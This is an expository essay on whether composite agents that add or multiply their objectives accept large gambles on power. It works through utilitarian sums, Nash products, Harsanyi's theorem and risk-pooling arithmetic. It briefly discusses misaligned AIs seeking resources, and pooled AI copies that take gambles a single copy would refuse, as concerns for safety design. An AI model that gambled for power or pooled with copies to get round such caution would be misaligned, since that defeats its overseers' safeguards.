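# Adding or multiplying objectives: utilitarian sums, Nash products and the appetite for large gambles on power

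## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent with several objectives needs a rule for turning them into a single choice. Under the familiar additive rule, the agent scores each option on each objective, multiplies each score by a weight, and picks the option with the highest total. Another rule, from bargaining theory, multiplies the scores together. The choice between the two is often a question of fairness, because multiplying protects an objective that adding would sacrifice. The rules may also differ in how they handle risk, particularly large gambles on power.

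The argument that an agent which multiplies its objectives will avoid large gambles on power uses the idea of concavity twice, and it isn't obvious that the idea means the same thing both times. The first use is about balance between objectives. A product shrinks sharply when one of its factors is small: ten times ten is 100, while nineteen times one is 19, although both pairs add up to 20. An agent that multiplies its objectives therefore leans towards balanced results, which makes its rule concave across the objectives. The second use is about risk. Concavity is also the standard mark of an agent that dislikes risk, so on this argument an agent that multiplies should turn down all-or-nothing bids for resources and prefer to build them up slowly.

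Some AI safety researchers would like agents to be cautious in this way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training AIs to be risk-averse about resources could provide a failsafe. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would then tend to choose low-risk, low-reward strategies. If multiplying an agent's objectives also produced this caution, developers would not have to train for it separately.

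### Utility, and agents made of parts

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines a Mr Smith who will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. If Smith's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, such as that he can compare any two prospects and his rankings never run in a circle, the toss has a utility exactly halfway between the utilities of the two cars.

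These numbers have no natural zero point and no natural unit. If we add a constant to all of Smith's utilities, or double them all, he makes the same choices as before. This isn't a problem when we consider Smith alone, but it becomes one when we combine his utilities with another person's, because a gain of three for Smith and a gain of three for Jones need not represent the same amount of anything.

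A composite agent makes its choices by combining several objectives according to a fixed rule. Each objective is called a component and has its own utility function. The components could be the shareholders of a company, the members of a team that acts as one, or several goals inside a single machine. The mathematics is the same in each case.

### Adding and multiplying

The weighted sum ranks options by

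w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the expected utility of component i and wᵢ is its weight. This is the utilitarian way of combining interests, and the economist John Harsanyi later gave it an axiomatic defence. The weights do two jobs at once: they express how much each component counts, and they convert the components' different units into a common one.

The Nash product ranks options by

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

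where dᵢ is the zero point of component i, the level from which its gains start. In bargaining theory the zero point is the disagreement point, what each party gets if the talks fail. Nash considered two bargainers and laid down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. There should be no other available settlement that both would prefer. If the situation is symmetrical, the two should gain equally. And if a settlement is right for a wide set of possible deals, it should remain right when some of the other deals drop out. Nash proved that only one settlement meets all of these conditions, the one at which the product of the two gains is largest. In his version both exponents equal 1.

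His worked example shows how the two rules come apart. Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In Nash's solution Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. From Nash's table of values, Bill comes out 12 ahead and Jack 5 ahead, so the product is 60 and the sum is 17. Now let Bill keep the ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. Bill's gain rises to 14 and Jack's falls to 4. The sum goes up to 18, but the product drops to 56. Someone who adds leaves the ball with Bill, and someone who multiplies gives up a unit of the total so that Jack gets more. (Adding also requires treating Bill's units and Jack's as comparable, an assumption that Nash avoids.)

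Multiplying avoids it because the units cancel. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, a paper on assigning objects to people, proves the point for a product of this kind: rescale any one person's utilities and every option's product changes by the same factor, so the best option stays the best. She also notes that the option with the largest product is the option with the largest sum of logarithms of the gains. That gives the Nash product a second form,

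w₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ ln(u₂ − d₂) + … + wₙ ln(uₙ − dₙ)

which is often the easier one to work with.

When objectives are multiplied, their weights become exponents. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), which explains step by step how to build a composite agent by multiplication, uses the example of a company where each shareholder gets one factor in the product per vote. A shareholder with three votes contributes the same factor three times, which is equivalent to raising that shareholder's gain to the third power. Dividing all the exponents by the total number of votes doesn't change which option wins, so the weights can also be shares that sum to one. With two equal components, each exponent is one half, and the product is the ordinary geometric mean.

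A drawback of multiplying is that the best option depends on where the zero points are set. Suppose two components divide ten units and each values its share linearly. With both zero points at 0 and equal weights, the product is largest when each gets five. If the first component's zero point rises to 4, perhaps because it could secure four units by itself, the best division becomes seven and three, which leaves each component three units above its zero point. Moving a zero point doesn't affect which option has the largest weighted sum, because it changes every option's sum by the same amount.

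So someone has to choose the zero points, and proposals differ. Nash sets them at the outcome without cooperation. Aldridge uses what each person could expect from a random assignment. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* uses each member's best alternative outside the team. All three must handle losses, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so a naive calculation could pick an option that leaves both parties worse off. Aldridge sets the product to zero whenever anyone falls below the zero point, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* removes such options before multiplying.

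The current interest in multiplying as a general principle of choice, and not only as a way to settle bargains, owes a good deal to Scott Garrabrant's 2022 essays on what he named "geometric rationality". One of them, *The Geometric Expectation* (Garrabrant, 2022), replaces the usual average with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results together. For Garrabrant, Nash bargaining is what this average produces when you are uncertain which of the parties you are, and the weights are the probabilities of being each one.

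### Risk aversion in resources

Resources here are things like money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a report for the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI that would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the AI gives up $10 of average value to avoid the uncertainty. The AI may want money only as a means to something else, such as paperclips or knowledge, and still treat each extra dollar as less useful than the one before.

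On a graph with resources along the bottom and utility up the side, diminishing usefulness appears as a concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line represents an agent that is neutral about risk, and a curve that steepens represents one that seeks it. In *Attitudes toward Risk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Wolitzky states the theorem that a decision-maker is risk-averse if and only if the utility function is concave. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which an agent that multiplies its objectives need not do.

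The certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount that the agent ranks equal to it, is a convenient measure of the agent's attitude to risk. For a risk-averse agent, it never exceeds the gamble's average, and the gap is how much of that average the agent would give up to avoid the risk.

Two concave utility curves matter for what follows. The first is the logarithm, u(w) = ln w, where w without a subscript stands for wealth. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Utility grows without limit as wealth increases, though very slowly, and falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

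The second curve is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which has the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). The coefficient α sets how quickly the curve bends. CARA does have a ceiling of 1, which utility approaches but never reaches as wealth grows. With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, an agent with $500 already has a utility of about 0.993, so owning the rest of the universe would add less than 0.007.

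The curves also differ in how the agent's risk aversion changes as it gets richer. Economists measure local risk aversion by −u″(w)/u′(w), the curvature divided by the slope. For the logarithm this equals 1/w, which shrinks as wealth grows. For CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) it equals α at every wealth level. The table gives certainty equivalents, as gains over existing wealth, for a 50% chance of winning $100 and otherwise nothing.

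| Existing wealth | Logarithm | CARA with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $23.17 | $37.99 |
| $100 | $41.42 | $37.99 |
| $1,000 | $48.81 | $37.99 |

The CARA agent always takes Thornley and MacAskill's $40. The logarithmic agent takes it only while its wealth is below $80, and above that it prefers the gamble. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture chapter *Attitudes Towards Risk* notes that some find it more plausible that people take bigger risks as they get richer, as the logarithmic agent does. Thornley and MacAskill recommend CARA for an AI, partly because the AI wouldn't become bolder as its wealth grew.

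How cautious an agent looks also depends on the size of the bet, because a short enough piece of any smooth utility curve is nearly straight. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of a CARA agent with α = 0.000001, which is almost risk-neutral for small bets: it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a half-chance of $2,001. Yet its utility is bounded too, and it becomes very risk-averse when the stakes run to many millions of dollars.

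### Two meanings of "concave"

It is now possible to see what the opening argument runs together. Start with ten units, two components that value their shares linearly from zero, and no uncertainty whatever. Give each component five and the geometric mean of their gains is 5. Give one of them nine and the other one, and it is 3. A composite agent that multiplies prefers the even division, and what it dislikes is unevenness across components. (The geometric mean and the logarithm of the product are concave in the strict sense. The raw product isn't, since doubling both gains quadruples it. All three pick the same division here, but they can disagree once chance enters.)

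An agent with a single component and logarithmic utility can either take five units for sure or toss a fair coin for nine units or one. Its certainty equivalent for the toss is three units, so it takes the five. It chooses this way because it dislikes unevenness across possible outcomes, which is risk aversion. A dislike of unevenness between components is not risk aversion, and it can't explain this choice because the agent has only one component.

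The same numbers appear both times because both calculations take the geometric mean of nine and one, the first across components and the second across possible futures. Garrabrant treats Nash bargaining and Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets, as instances of one pattern. Nash bargaining averages over who you might be, and Kelly betting averages over how the bets might turn out. The mathematical parallel seems right, but it doesn't let us infer a dislike of risk from a dislike of unevenness between components, or the reverse. Suppose a coin toss will give both components nine units each or both components one unit each. They end up equal either way, so a dislike of unevenness between them is no reason to avoid the gamble. Whether the composite should prefer a sure five units each depends on how it handles the probabilities, which the instruction to multiply the components doesn't specify.

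### The running example

A simple choice will serve to compare the rules. A composite agent has two components with equal weights. They share all of its resources equally, each values its share linearly, and both zero points are 0. The agent has two options:

- The steady plan ends with 11 units for sure, which is 5.5 for each component.
- The grab ends with 1,000 units with chance p, which is 500 each, and otherwise with 1 unit, which is half a unit each.

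The grab is a single attempt to acquire a very large amount. The agent can't try a tenth of it first or stop halfway.

The two components value resources linearly, so neither is risk-averse by itself, and any caution the composite shows must come from the rule that combines them. They share equally, so they never disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Failure leaves one unit instead of none, which keeps the logarithms finite. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer, sometimes by a lot.

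For each rule, we want to find the break-even chance, the value of p at which the agent is indifferent between the grab and the steady plan. An agent with a break-even chance of one in two needs at least even odds before it gives up its 11 units, while one with a break-even chance of one in a million would give them up for almost any chance of getting the thousand.

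## How a weighted sum treats a gamble

In the running example, consider an agent that adds its components, with both weights set to 1. The steady plan scores 5.5 + 5.5 = 11. The grab scores 500 + 500 = 1,000 if it succeeds and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it fails, so with a success probability of p it averages 1,000p + (1 − p). The two options tie when 999p = 10, so the break-even chance is 10/999, or about 1%. At a 2% chance of success, the agent chooses the grab over a certain score of 11, even though the grab fails 49 times out of 50.

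A single agent with linear utility who owned all the resources would have the same break-even chance. Adding makes the composite neither more cautious nor bolder, because summing the components' expected utilities gives the same total as adding their utilities within each outcome and then averaging across outcomes.

A weighted sum is risk-neutral about utility. If a coin toss would leave a component with a utility of either 0 or 10, the toss contributes as much to the total as a sure 5 would. Whether the agent is also risk-neutral about resources depends on how its components turn resources into utility.

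### Where the caution comes from

Suppose each component now has logarithmic utility over its own half. The grab and the steady plan tie when

p ln 500 + (1 − p) ln 0.5 = ln 5.5

Success would leave a component with 1,000 times as much as failure would, and the steady plan would leave it with 11 times as much as failure. The equation therefore simplifies to p = ln 11 / ln 1,000, which is about 0.35. The rule for combining the components hasn't changed, but the composite now gambles only when the chance of success is above this threshold.

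With CARA components the answer depends on the coefficient α, measured here per unit of resources.

| Utility of each component | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 4.9% |
| Logarithm | 34.7% |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | 39.3% |
| CARA, α = 1 | 99.3% |

A component with α = 1 already has a utility of 0.996 at 5.5 units, so gaining the thousand would add almost nothing, while failure would take away most of what it has. In every row, a component deciding about its own half alone would have the same break-even chance as the composite. If the two components had different utility functions, the composite's break-even chance would fall between theirs, since a sum can't be higher for the grab when both of its terms are lower.

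### The aggregation theorem

One could reply that this is a fact about sums, and that nothing obliges an agent to use one. When John Harsanyi took up the question, economists allowed almost any formula for combining people's utilities into a measure of social welfare, provided that it rose when somebody gained and nobody lost. A product of gains would have qualified. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that much weaker-looking assumptions about risk leave only the weighted sum. For a composite agent there are three:

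- Each component maximises expected utility.
- The composite maximises expected utility too.
- The composite satisfies the Pareto condition: it prefers whatever every component prefers, and it is indifferent wherever all of them are.

The first two assumptions include the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change the preference between them. If all three assumptions hold, the composite's utility function must be a weighted sum of the components' utility functions, plus a constant that does not affect any choice.

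Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. We want to know how the composite should value an outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. Consider two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

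Ann has a half-chance of an apple in either toss and Bob has a half-chance of a strawberry, so each is indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto condition, the composite must be indifferent too. Let the composite's utility be zero when both get coconuts. Since the composite maximises expected utility, half the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal half the value of "apple for Ann alone" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob alone". The joint outcome is therefore worth the sum of the two individual outcomes.

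We can now connect those parts to Ann's and Bob's own utilities. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with 60% probability and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so the composite must be indifferent too, and it must value Ann's apple at 60% of Ann's banana. Ann's weight is the value the composite puts on her banana.

The argument depends on indifference between the two tosses. An agent that judged every outcome by the product of gains above a coconut would prefer the joint toss, because it offers a half-chance of a positive product. The split toss always leaves somebody with no gain, so its product is always zero. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics of the theorem have attacked this step in two ways. Some keep the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain and drop it for uncertain ones, and others give up independence.

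The fruit proof assumes that we can give something to Ann without affecting Bob. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, avoids this assumption with a short argument for any finite list of outcomes. Each utility function is written as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the composite's list contained some part that no combination of the components' lists and a constant could reproduce, then shifting the probabilities slightly along that part would change the composite's expected utility but no component's. This would violate the Pareto condition, so there can be no such part.

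Indifference alone doesn't guarantee positive weights. An agent that maximised *minus* the sum of its components' utilities would be indifferent whenever they all were, and would otherwise work against them. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. When the components agree that one option is better than another, the stronger half of the Pareto condition provides that postulate by requiring the composite to prefer what every component prefers.

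Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that if all the individuals share one utility function and the planner who acts for them also maximises expected utility, the planner's utility function must be that same function. The two components of the running example always get equal shares and both value them linearly, so they share a utility function over outcomes. A composite that meets the three assumptions must therefore have a break-even chance of 10/999 for the grab. An agent that is more cautious than each of its components must violate at least one of the assumptions.

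How strongly this constrains an agent depends on what its components are. Hänni lists many possible cases, including a family acting for its members, a person unsure which moral theory is right, and an AI acting for a collection of humans, but he doubts that the theorem fits all of them. Some composite agents may have preferences of their own that they don't hold on behalf of any part, and he thinks this is likely if we divide a human mind into subagents. The Pareto condition is much less appealing for such an agent.

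The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows what can go wrong when they disagree, using the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. The first gets a utility of 1 from winning and −5 from losing, and the second gets 1 from winning and 0 from losing. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so the duel has a positive expected utility for both (0.10 and 0.85), while not fighting has zero. Averaging their utilities gives 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Averaging their beliefs makes each result equally likely. The pair's expected utility is then −0.75, so a composite that adds in this way would refuse a duel that both men want. The problem doesn't arise if the components inside one machine work from a single set of probabilities, as they may well do.

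### One component can carry the sum

The theorem establishes that weights exist but not what they should be. Harsanyi observes that even two people with identical preferences over uncertain prospects could have utility scales of different sizes. The composite's decision can depend entirely on how someone sets those sizes.

In a variant of the running example, a successful grab gives all 1,000 units to component A and none to component B. Failure still leaves half a unit each, and the steady plan still gives 5.5 each. The break-even chance is still 10/999, because a sum with equal weights and linear components depends only on the total, which hasn't changed. At a 2% chance of success, the grab raises A's expected utility from 5.5 to 20.49 and lowers B's from 5.5 to 0.49. The composite attempts the grab because A's gain of 14.99 outweighs B's loss of 5.01.

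Multiplying all of B's utilities by four doesn't change B's choices, but it raises B's loss to 20.04, so the composite refuses the gamble. Any factor above about three would have reversed the decision.

A larger prize can reverse the result again. With B's utilities still multiplied by four, a prize of a little over 25 million units makes the grab worthwhile at a one-in-a-million chance, although B gets nothing from success. Philosophers call a being whose gains outweigh everyone else's in this way a utility monster. In a comment on an online essay about Harsanyi's theorem, Nebel suggests that such domination requires an assumption beyond the theorem's premises, such as that utilities have no upper limit.

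Putting a ceiling on utility makes a large difference. Suppose A and B both have CARA utility with α = 0.1 and equal weights, and success again gives everything to A. A's utility cannot exceed 1, however large the prize, and B's falls to 0. The break-even chance of success is now 83%. Raising A's weight tenfold lowers it to 44%. No increase in A's weight can lower it below 39%, because that is the chance A would need if it were deciding alone.

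The composite therefore takes on the risk attitude of its dominant component. The worrying case is a linear component with very large stakes combined with cautious ones. Suppose again that sharing is equal, with one linear component and one CARA component with α = 0.1, weighted so that a first unit is worth about the same to both. The CARA component alone would need a 39% chance of success to accept the gamble, but the composite needs only 1.7%. Raising that to 20% would require making the CARA component's weight more than fifty times larger. A cautious component is therefore a weak safeguard, because one incautious objective is enough to bring the whole agent close to risk neutrality when the prize is large.

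### Sharing a risk makes a group bolder

All of these cases fixed in advance how the components would divide the resources. An agent that can choose the division can spread a loss so that no component suffers much from it. Economists worked out the consequences for groups of people, starting with insurers that pass risks on to each other. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that if each insurer takes the price of risk as given, the market generally fails to reach an arrangement that can't be improved for one insurer without harming another. The insurers must negotiate to reach such an arrangement. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, extended the analysis to syndicates, his term for groups that make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He asked when such a group could act on a single utility function of its own.

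Risk tolerance is the reciprocal of local risk aversion. With wealth in dollars, a CARA component with α = 0.01 has a risk tolerance of $100, and a logarithmic component has a risk tolerance equal to its wealth.

When a group divides its resources efficiently, its members' tolerances add. To see why, suppose a composite divides whatever total it has so as to make its weighted sum as large as possible. At the best division an extra dollar must add the same amount to the sum wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a dollar would improve the result. Now let the total rise by one dollar. An extra dollar becomes slightly less valuable to the composite, by a fraction 1/T, where T is the composite's risk tolerance. It must become less valuable to every component by that same fraction. Each dollar that component i receives reduces the value of its next dollar by a fraction 1/Tᵢ, so component i must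 receive Tᵢ/T of the new dollar. These shares have to add up to one dollar, and therefore

T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) obtained a similar result for a whole market in *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*. They showed that a single decision-maker can approximately represent many agents with the same beliefs, and that its risk tolerance is the sum of theirs when prices lead to risk-free consumption.

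The sum of the tolerances is larger than any one of them, so the group accepts more risk than its boldest member would alone. Two CARA components with α = 0.01 and α = 0.03 have tolerances of $100 and about $33. Their combined tolerance is about $133, which corresponds to an α of 0.0075, and the bolder component takes three-quarters of every gain and loss. For CARA components, the weights affect only fixed transfers between them, so rescaling one component's utility would change who ends up with more but not which gambles on the common pot the composite accepts.

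The effect is large when there are many components. Take 100 CARA components, each with α = 0.01, and an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $500. The gamble is worth $250 on average. A single component bearing all of it would refuse, and would pay up to about $431 to avoid it. If the components split the result equally, each faces an even chance of winning $10 or losing $5, which it values as much as a certain $2.22. The group as a whole has a risk tolerance of $10,000, or an effective α of 0.0001, and values the gamble at about $222. Eleven components is the smallest group that would accept the gamble.

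This doesn't conflict with the Pareto condition. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a group that can leave the status quo only if its members unanimously agree on both a risk and how to divide the payoff. The 100 components would agree, because each refuses the whole gamble but wants the hundredth of it that the group offers.

The gamble has to stay the same size as the group grows. If the stakes rose to a $100,000 gain or a $50,000 loss, each of the 100 components would again face a gain of $1,000 or a loss of $500, and the group would refuse. The components must also be able to share the losses, because pooling the gains would do little for a component that had to bear the full $500 whenever the gamble failed. Differing beliefs complicate the arrangement, and *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result on this point. When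 beliefs differ, a rule that gives each member a fixed share of the payoff, plus or minus a fixed amount, is enough for a syndicate to exist, but other kinds of rule can also work.

In the running example, the prize and the loss from failure belong to the composite as a whole, so dividing it into more components can change its decision. With CARA components that each have α = 0.1 and share equally, the break-even chance is 63% for one component, 39% for two, 9.5% for ten and 1.6% for a hundred. If developers relied on CARA utility to keep an AI cautious, many copies that pooled their pay would likewise accept gambles that a single copy would refuse. With logarithmic components, the break-even chance stays at 35% however many there are, because their risk tolerances add up to the group's total wealth, which is the tolerance of one logarithmic agent who owned everything.

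## Three ways to multiply objectives under uncertainty

When nothing is uncertain, the Nash product, any root of it and its logarithm all lead a composite agent to the same choices. Under uncertainty, they can lead to different choices, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

Three agents that all multiply their objectives can still choose differently between the earlier coin toss, which gives both components nine units each or both one unit each, and a sure five units each. The first agent calculates each component's expected amount before multiplying. Each component expects five units under either option, so both options score 5 × 5 = 25 and the agent is indifferent. The second multiplies within each outcome and then averages, which gives the toss a score of (81 + 1)/2 = 41, so it takes the toss. The third averages the logarithms of the two products,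 which makes the toss equivalent to a certain product of 9. This is less than the sure option's 25, so it declines the toss.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

From here on, uᵢ stands for the utility of component i in one particular outcome, and E[…] for the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The product of expectations averages first. It takes each component's expected utility, subtracts the zero point, and multiplies the results:

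(E[u₁] − d₁)^w₁ × … × (E[uₙ] − dₙ)^wₙ

The expected logarithm takes the logarithm of the Nash product in each outcome, and averages last:

E[w₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + … + wₙ ln(uₙ − dₙ)]

The expected product also averages last, but leaves out the logarithm:

E[(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ]

The weights in the expected product are all 1 unless stated otherwise, so that it averages the plain product of the gains.

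Nash averaged over uncertainty before multiplying. Utilities in his theory apply to uncertain prospects as well as certain ones, so a coin toss enters the bargaining as one expected utility for each party. Aldridge also multiplies expected gains. So does Garrabrant, though his wording makes this easy to miss. *The Geometric Expectation* describes Nash bargaining as maximising an expected logarithm, but that expectation is over which person you might be. The quantity inside the logarithm is already an expected utility, averaged over uncertainty about the world. One commenter on the essay writes the combination as G[E[U]], with a geometric average outside and an ordinary one inside.

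In Kelly betting, by contrast, the logarithm applies to the bettor's wealth in each outcome. An agent could fairly call itself geometrically rational whether it followed Garrabrant's account of bargaining and used the product of expectations, or applied the Kelly method to the whole Nash product and used the expected logarithm.

*Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) uses both the expected product and the product of expectations. It studies how to divide items whose value nobody knows until after the division, and it defines Nash welfare as the plain product of utilities. The "ex-ante" value multiplies expected utilities (the product of expectations), while the "ex-post" value averages the product over outcomes (the expected product).

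### The grab under each rule

In the running example, each component has an expected value of 500p + 0.5(1 − p) units under the grab and 5.5 under the steady plan. Under the product of expectations, the agent compares the squares of these two numbers. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the options tie when the grab's expected value per component is also 5.5, at p = 10/999, or about 1.0%. The weighted sum has the same break-even chance, so multiplying the objectives here doesn't change the agent's caution.

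Under the expected logarithm, the tie comes when

p ln(500 × 500) + (1 − p) ln(0.5 × 0.5) = ln(5.5 × 5.5)

Each term is the logarithm of a square, so halving both sides gives the same equation as the weighted sum for components with logarithmic utility. The break-even chance is therefore also 34.7%. The two match because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expected logarithm is a weighted sum that treats each component's utility as if it were the logarithm of its gain. In the example, the components' utilities are linear in resources, so the rule is more cautious about risk than those utilities imply.

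Under the expected product, the agent is indifferent when 250,000p + 0.25(1 − p) = 30.25, which gives a break-even chance of about 0.012%, or one in 8,300. The agent would gamble its 11 units at odds that no component would accept if it decided alone.

We can also fix the chance of success at one in five and ask what guaranteed amount each agent would value as much as the grab.

| Rule | Break-even chance | Certainty equivalent at p = 0.2 |
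|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.0% | 200.8 units |
| Product of expectations | 1.0% | 200.8 units |
| Expected logarithm | 34.7% | 4.0 units |
| Expected product | 0.012% | 447.2 units |

The grab yields 200.8 units on average. An agent that maximizes the expected product would turn down a sure 440 units to attempt it, even though it fails four times out of five. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm would trade the gamble for about four units, because it counts gains by how many times they multiply what it has. Going from 1 unit to 1,000 means multiplying by ten three times. A one-in-five chance of those three steps counts as 0.6 of a step, and 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4.

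### What decides the attitude to risk

These results hold for any gamble, as long as the components are linear, their zero points are 0 and their shares stay the same in every outcome. Let W be the composite's total resources and let component i receive the fraction sᵢ. Its gain is then sᵢW, and the Nash product is

(s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ) × W^k

where k is the sum of the weights. The part in brackets is the same for every option, so it drops out of any comparison. What remains depends only on the total:

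- The product of expectations ranks options by (E[W])^k, and therefore by E[W]. The agent is risk-neutral in resources.
- The expected logarithm ranks them by E[ln W]. The agent has logarithmic utility over the total, however many components there are.
- The expected product ranks them by E[W^k]. With n components and weights of 1, this is E[Wⁿ], and an agent with two or more components is risk-seeking.

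The sizes of the shares don't matter as long as they are fixed. If one component always gets nine-tenths of the total and the other always gets a tenth, all the figures in the table stay the same. This would not hold if success changed the shares, for instance by giving everything to one component. The product of expectations gives a neutral result here because the components are themselves risk-neutral. If they all had the same curved utility function over equal shares, they would all have the same expected utility, and the composite would have the same attitude to risk as they do.

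The expected product favours gambles more strongly as the number of components grows. A logarithmic agent's local risk aversion is 1/W. For Wⁿ it is −(n − 1)/W, so an agent with two components is as fond of small risks as a logarithmic agent is averse to them. With three components, the break-even chance for the grab falls to 1.3 in a million. With ten, it is about 2.6 in 10²⁰, and the certainty equivalent at a one-in-five chance rises to 851 units. The certainty equivalent approaches the full 1,000 units as more components are added.

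The scale of the weights matters in the same way, so ignoring it, which is harmless under certainty, becomes dangerous under uncertainty. In the company described earlier, each shareholder contributes one factor to the product per vote. Suppose it has two shareholders with one vote each, and a stock split gives them two votes each. The ranking of options with certain outcomes stays the same, because the new product is the old one squared. But if the company uses the expected product, its break-even chance for the grab drops from one in 8,300 to one in 68 million.

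Shrinking the weights has the opposite effect. With two weights of one half, the product becomes the geometric mean, k equals 1, and the agent is risk-neutral. With two weights of a quarter, the break-even chance is 7.6%, and as the weights shrink towards zero it approaches 34.7%, the break-even chance for the expected logarithm. Rescaling the weights to sum to one, even just for tidiness, would therefore change which gambles the agent accepts.

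Other averages share the geometric mean's risk neutrality. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), a paper on combining the objectives of learning agents, uses a family of averages called generalised means, which runs from the ordinary average to the smallest value, with the geometric mean in between. Averages closer to the minimum are more egalitarian because they give uneven gains a lower score. But every average in the family doubles when all the gains double. With fixed shares, each is therefore proportional to the total W, so an agent that maximises its expected value is risk-neutral in W.

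This applies even to an agent that cares only about its worst-off component. In the running example, that component has 5.5 units under the steady plan, 500 after a successful grab and 0.5 after a failed one, so the break-even chance is again 1.0%. A composite can therefore dislike unevenness between its components to any degree and still be willing to attempt a grab with a 2% chance of success, if the components win and lose together.

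### Why multiplying can encourage gambling

Neither component in the running example likes risk for its own sake, yet the expected product turns them into an agent that does. The explanation is correlation. For any two uncertain gains x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y)

where the covariance, Cov(x, y), is positive when the gains tend to be high together and low together. The left-hand side is the expected product. The first term on the right is the product of expectations, so the covariance is the entire difference between the two rules.

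In a shared grab with a 1% chance of success, each component's expected winnings are 5.495 units, so the product of expectations is 30.2, just short of the steady plan's 30.25. The covariance adds about 2,470 to the expected product. Multiplication makes each component's winnings more valuable when the other also has winnings, and a successful grab gives both components large winnings at once.

When the gains are independent, their covariance is zero and the two rules agree. Igarashi and Oh use this fact to prove that, for any number of people with independent utilities, a division that maximises ex-ante Nash welfare also maximises ex-post Nash welfare. In one of their examples, two fishers divide three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds are well known, and each yields five tons of each fish. The third is unexplored, and for each species independently,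 it has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds nothing.

If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects ten tons, and the Nash product is 100, whether calculated as the product of expectations or as the expected product. If they take one known ground each and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina expects five tons and Sam 15, and the product is 75. Both methods therefore favour the first division, which leaves Sam with no fish 99 times in 100. An agent that used the expected logarithm would reject that division, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Igarashi and Oh are interested in envy, and the chance that neither fisher will envy the other is just under 1% under the first division, against 99% under the second.

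To isolate the effect of correlation in the running example, we hold each component's own prospects fixed and change only how the two results are related. In a shared grab, both components win or neither does. In a second arrangement, each makes its own independent attempt. In a third, at most one can win. The table gives the break-even value of p for each arrangement.

| Rule | Both or neither | Independent | Never both |
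|---|---|---|---|
| Product of expectations | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected logarithm | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| Expected geometric mean | 1.0% | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Expected product | 0.012% | 1.0% | 6.0% |

With the expected product, the agent's attitude to risk depends on how the components' outcomes are correlated. It is reckless about a shared jackpot, neutral about independent ones, and somewhat cautious when one component's win rules out the other's. The geometric mean makes the agent cautious about independent risks, because a square root rises more slowly as its argument grows. For a shared jackpot, the added value of winning together exactly cancels this caution, leaving the agent risk-neutral.

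### Attitudes to correlation

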